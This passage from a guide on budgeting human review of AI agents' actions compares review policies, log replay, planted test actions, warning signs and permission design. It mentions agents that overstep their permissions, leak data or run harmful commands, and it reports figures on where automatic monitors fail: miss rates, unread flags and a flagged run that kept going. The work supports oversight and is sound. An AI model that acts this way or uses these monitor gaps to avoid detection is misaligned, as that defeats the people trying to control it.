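| Policy | Ordinary day | Severe actions last | Twice as many moderate actions |
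|---|---|---|---|
| First 50 actions | 15 | 5 | 19 |
| Random 5% of actions | 15 | 15 | 19 |
| Everything worth at least 1, until the reviews run out | 145 | 50 | 100 |
| Severe actions only | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| All severe and a random 44% of moderate | 227 | 193 | 156 |
| Price rule (η = 0.4) | 237 | 56 | 237 |
| Plan with 15 reserved, 30 paced and 5 audits | 228 | 230 | 229 |
| Hindsight optimum | 240 | 240 | 240 |

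Without chance variation, the 44% rule would reach 240 on an ordinary day. The price rule does best on ordinary days but, as the section on pacing shows, can run short before a late burst of severe actions. The plan does about nine points worse than the price rule on an ordinary day and 174 points better on a day that ends with ten severe actions, so it is the better choice if more than about one day in 20 ends that way. Releasing part of the reserve late on an ordinary day, as in step 4, recovers about three of the nine points.

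Most of the difference here comes from the reserve. Using the 30 moderate reviews on the first 30 moderate actions would give the same totals, since all moderate actions are worth the same. Pacing the reviews through the day helps when later moderate actions are worse than earlier ones, or when customers expect the same protection all day.

A team testing real policies can compare them by harm-weighted recall, the share of harm in the test traffic that reviews avert. Plain recall, which counts actions instead of harm, can rank policies in the wrong order. Reviewing everything worth at least 1 covers 50 of the day's 100 severe and moderate actions but averts 48% of the harm, while reviewing only severe actions covers ten and averts 67%. Both figures should be reported with a fixed budget, because reviewing more actions raises recall under almost any policy. With 50 reviews, the maximum harm-weighted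 recall is 80%.

Stress runs should cover the reviewing system as well as the traffic. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* describes an approval queue for decisions that agents were not allowed to make. An audit found that some of its scripts let actions through when a required component was missing. The book recommends sending a real rejection through the system to see whether it stops anything. A team can also replay a normal day with one reviewer absent, or with ten severe actions in each of two sessions, a total of 20 that would exceed a reserve of 15.

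### Replaying the log

A team can test a new policy without risk by replaying its log of past actions. The software goes through the actions in their original order, with the scores they had at the time, and records which ones the new policy would have sent to a person. This shows how many reviews the policy would have used each hour and when it would have used up the budget. The team doesn't need to know which actions were harmful to measure this.

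Estimating how much harm the policy would have averted is much harder because of selective feedback. Suppose ten harmful actions arrive each day. Under the old rule, reviewers catch four and the other six run unnoticed. A new rule would send reviewers two of those four and five of those six, so they would catch seven. But a replay that treats every unreviewed action as harmless is biased towards the rule that produced the log, so it would count four catches for the old rule and only two for the new one.

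Random audits correct this bias, but slowly. Each of the five daily audits represents 191 of the 955 actions outside the targeted reviews. In 60 days the audits would find about two of the harmful actions that the old rule misses, which is consistent with anywhere from one to 23 misses a day. A team will therefore learn that its rule misses harmful actions long before it learns which of two similar rules misses fewer.

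*Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms* (2010) describes a cleaner method for websites that choose articles at random while collecting data. The method replays the log and keeps a record only if the new policy makes the same choice as the log. With K equally likely options, it keeps only 1/K of the data, but the resulting estimate is unbiased. Few teams could choose at random whether to review each payment, so most would have to rely on a small random share and weight it.

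Discarding records also distorts any test of pacing. *Improving offline evaluation of contextual bandit algorithms via bootstrapping techniques* (2014) points out that when a replay keeps one in K records, time passes K times faster for the policy than in reality. If a replay keeps half of a 1,000-action day, a team with 50 reviews appears to have one for every ten actions instead of every 20, and a gradual change in traffic appears to happen twice as fast. It is safer to test pacing on the complete log of scores and use the audits only to estimate harm.

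Even a good log can omit the reason a reviewer stopped an action, such as something a colleague said. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) shows that when decisions depend on unrecorded information like this, the data may give only a range for a policy's performance. Differences between reviewers can narrow that range. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) describes bail research that used the nearly random assignment of cases to strict and lenient judges. Similarly, if software assigns actions to reviewers at random, the outcomes of borderline actions that only lenient reviewers approve show what strict reviewers have been preventing, at least where the harm becomes visible.

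Nobody can observe what a blocked action would have done. Doctors have a similar problem when a treatment decision prevents them from learning whether a patient would have recovered. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) scores predictions against the real outcome where there is one, and against experts' judgments where there isn't. A review team can do the same when some actions were blocked, if it reports the two results separately. A replay still can't show how the agent would have continued after a different decision, so it becomes less reliable from the first point in a session where the new policy's decision differs from the logged one.

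### Planting test actions

A team can measure the catch rate by planting harmful-looking actions that can never run and counting how many the reviewers stop. Replay doesn't measure it, because the log doesn't record what reviewers missed. With 100 planted actions, a measured rate of 80% has a margin of error of about eight points. At two a day, the test takes 50 working days and uses 4% of the review budget. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues also suggest reusing real near misses. Experts first judge each case with plenty of time, and the team then checks how often reviewers reach the same answer under their normal load.

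The planted actions should enter where the agents' own actions do. If the automatic check sends 70% of them to a person and reviewers stop 60% of those, only 42% are caught overall, but a test of the reviewers alone would show 60%. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) propose such an end-to-end test for AI companies in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*. They know of no published test of the people who review what those companies' automatic monitors flag. Other fields already require something similar. US airport screeners see fictitious weapons on their X-ray feeds, and clinical laboratories have to process samples without knowing the results, which the regulator already has.

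Each planted harmful action needs a harmless twin, since a reviewer who stops everything would catch every harmful one. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) used twins to test automatic approvers for coding agents. One of them, CARE, blocked at least one command in 53% of the tasks in one benchmark, but frequent blocking doesn't show that an approver can recognize harm. In a second benchmark, CARE blocked the harmful command in 2.0% of the dangerous tasks and wrongly blocked 2.0% of the harmless twins, so its blocks there didn't distinguish harmful commands from harmless ones.

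Planted tests tend to make detection look better than it is, partly because people behave differently when they suspect a test. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that screeners at one airport caught 88% of planted threats. But 51 screeners who rated a sample of the images found visible flaws or implausible scenes, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse, in 34% of them. The same concern applies to software. Anthropic's check missed 5.7% of artificial attempts to leak data but 17% of real actions that overstepped. The two sets contain different kinds of action, so realism may explain only part of the gap.

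Planting may also make reviewers more alert. People overlook rare targets, and *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites a simulated baggage search in which misses quadrupled when targets fell from 50% of cases to 1%. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), 102 students searched for a letter T that was present in a tenth of the displays. Adding planted targets with feedback improved detection in the ordinary displays without significantly increasing false alarms. In a second experiment, the benefit was largest for the kind of target planted most often, so a team that plants only payments shouldn't expect better detection of database changes. In the breast-screening study, planted cases were no better than having two people check each image. The evidence therefore supports planting more strongly as a way to measure reviewers' performance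 than as a way to improve it.

Rarity also affects the random audits, since almost all the audited actions are harmless. If these actions arrive in a separate queue, reviewers will expect to find nothing, so the team should mix audits, targeted reviews and planted actions in one queue without labelling them.

A catch rate doesn't measure how common harmful actions are. *Randomization to Reduce Terror Threats at Large Venues* makes this point about security tests at stadiums and considers searching some visitors a second time. If 30 people carry contraband and the first search misses 30% of them, thoroughly re-searching a tenth of the crowd finds about one. A review team can combine audits with planted tests to estimate how many harmful actions a sample contained. If audits find three and reviewers catch half of the planted ones, the audited sample probably contained about six.

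### Warning signs

| Sign | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews gone by noon | The mandatory class is too broad, or one session is using up the reviews | Narrow the class, or have one person review the whole session |
| Reviews left unspent | The threshold is too high, or the reserve opens too late | Lower the threshold or release the reserve earlier |
| Nearly every review an approval | The actions are harmless, or reviewers have stopped reading | Plant test actions, then either raise the threshold or cut the load |
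| Audits finding more harm than the scores predict | The scores are overconfident or out of date | Recalibrate them, and meanwhile move reviews to the affected class |
| Waits growing from week to week | Reviewers are working close to capacity | Lower B, add reviewers or pause low-priority agents |

A few unused reviews are normal in a plan that holds a reserve. Other signs have to be compared with an expected number. If the scores imply that 10% of the reviewed actions are harmful and planted tests show a catch rate of 80%, reviewers who check 50 actions a day should stop about four of them. The probability that they stop none in a day is about 1.5%, so two such days in a row are worth investigating.

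The same comparison works for audits. If the scores predict that 0.2% of unreviewed actions are harmful, 300 audits should find 0.6 on average, and the chance of finding three or more is about 2%. An error in the scores moves the effective threshold by the same amount. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) says an agent should hand a case to a person when its chance of being right is below 1 − (cost of the person's time)/(cost of an error). If an error costs 20 times as much as asking, the threshold is 95%. An agent that overestimates its accuracy by ten points will act alone even when its true chance of being right is only 85%, and at that level acting alone loses, on average, three times as much as asking would.

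Teams should time the whole response, including what happens after the review. Pistillo and colleagues describe an incident in which OpenAI's monitor flagged an agent within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. A surge of flags can also overwhelm a small team. At 50 reviews a week, 5,000 flags would take nearly two years to clear.

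### More reviewers, better checks or fewer permissions

A team with a sound policy may still have too few reviews. The shadow price shows whether adding more would be worthwhile. Suppose the values in the example are hours of repair work and a review takes 9.6 minutes. The 51st review of the day goes to a moderate action and averts an hour of repairs, so it is clearly worthwhile, as is each additional review up to the hundredth. After that, only routine actions remain, and each review averts just 36 seconds of work. The right budget is therefore about 100 reviews a day, provided the team hires enough reviewers for everyone to stay alert.

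Adding reviewers does not solve the problem when there are far more flags than people can read. Pistillo and colleagues report that Anthropic's monitors flag about 100,000 records of its internal agents' work each week and that people read about 50 of them, after software has filtered and summarised the flags. Doubling the number of readers would still leave 99.9% of the flags unread.

A better automatic check can avert more harm than any realistic number of reviewers. If a check stops 83% of every kind of harm, as Anthropic's miss rate suggests, it averts 248 of the 299 hours at stake on the example day, which is more than 50 perfect reviews can. If the scores still rank the remaining actions correctly, those 50 reviews can then avert about 41 of the other 51 hours. That estimate is optimistic because people may miss the same actions as the check. Checks can also improve quickly. After the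 testing company Apollo Research attacked an earlier version, Anthropic reduced the check's miss rate on such attacks from 12% to 7%. Even in a set of attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the new version stopped about half of those the earlier version had missed, so the improvement extended beyond the examples it was shown.

Narrower permissions make some reviews unnecessary. Suppose six of the ten severe actions are direct changes to a production database that agents could make on a copy instead. Removing the permission to make them directly prevents 120 hours of harm a day and frees six reviews for moderate actions, but agents can no longer do any work that needs direct access.

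People often write permission rules that are broader than they look. Anthropic found that 43% of active command-line users had allowed their agent to run any program in a language such as Python, which in practice allows almost any command. In Yan's experiment, the share of out-of-scope actions blocked was 25 percentage points lower among people who wrote standing rules than among people who approved each action. Someone who knows the systems should write the rules, and the team should test the rules with planted actions too.

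Making actions easier to undo reduces the need for review without removing the agent's permission to take them. One system tested in *Shall We Approve?* had no approver, but the agent could revert its own changes. It did so in 66 of 102 dangerous runs, and three of those ended in harm, compared with 33 of the 36 runs in which it reverted nothing. This works only if the agent notices its mistake, and it can't take back an email or a payment.
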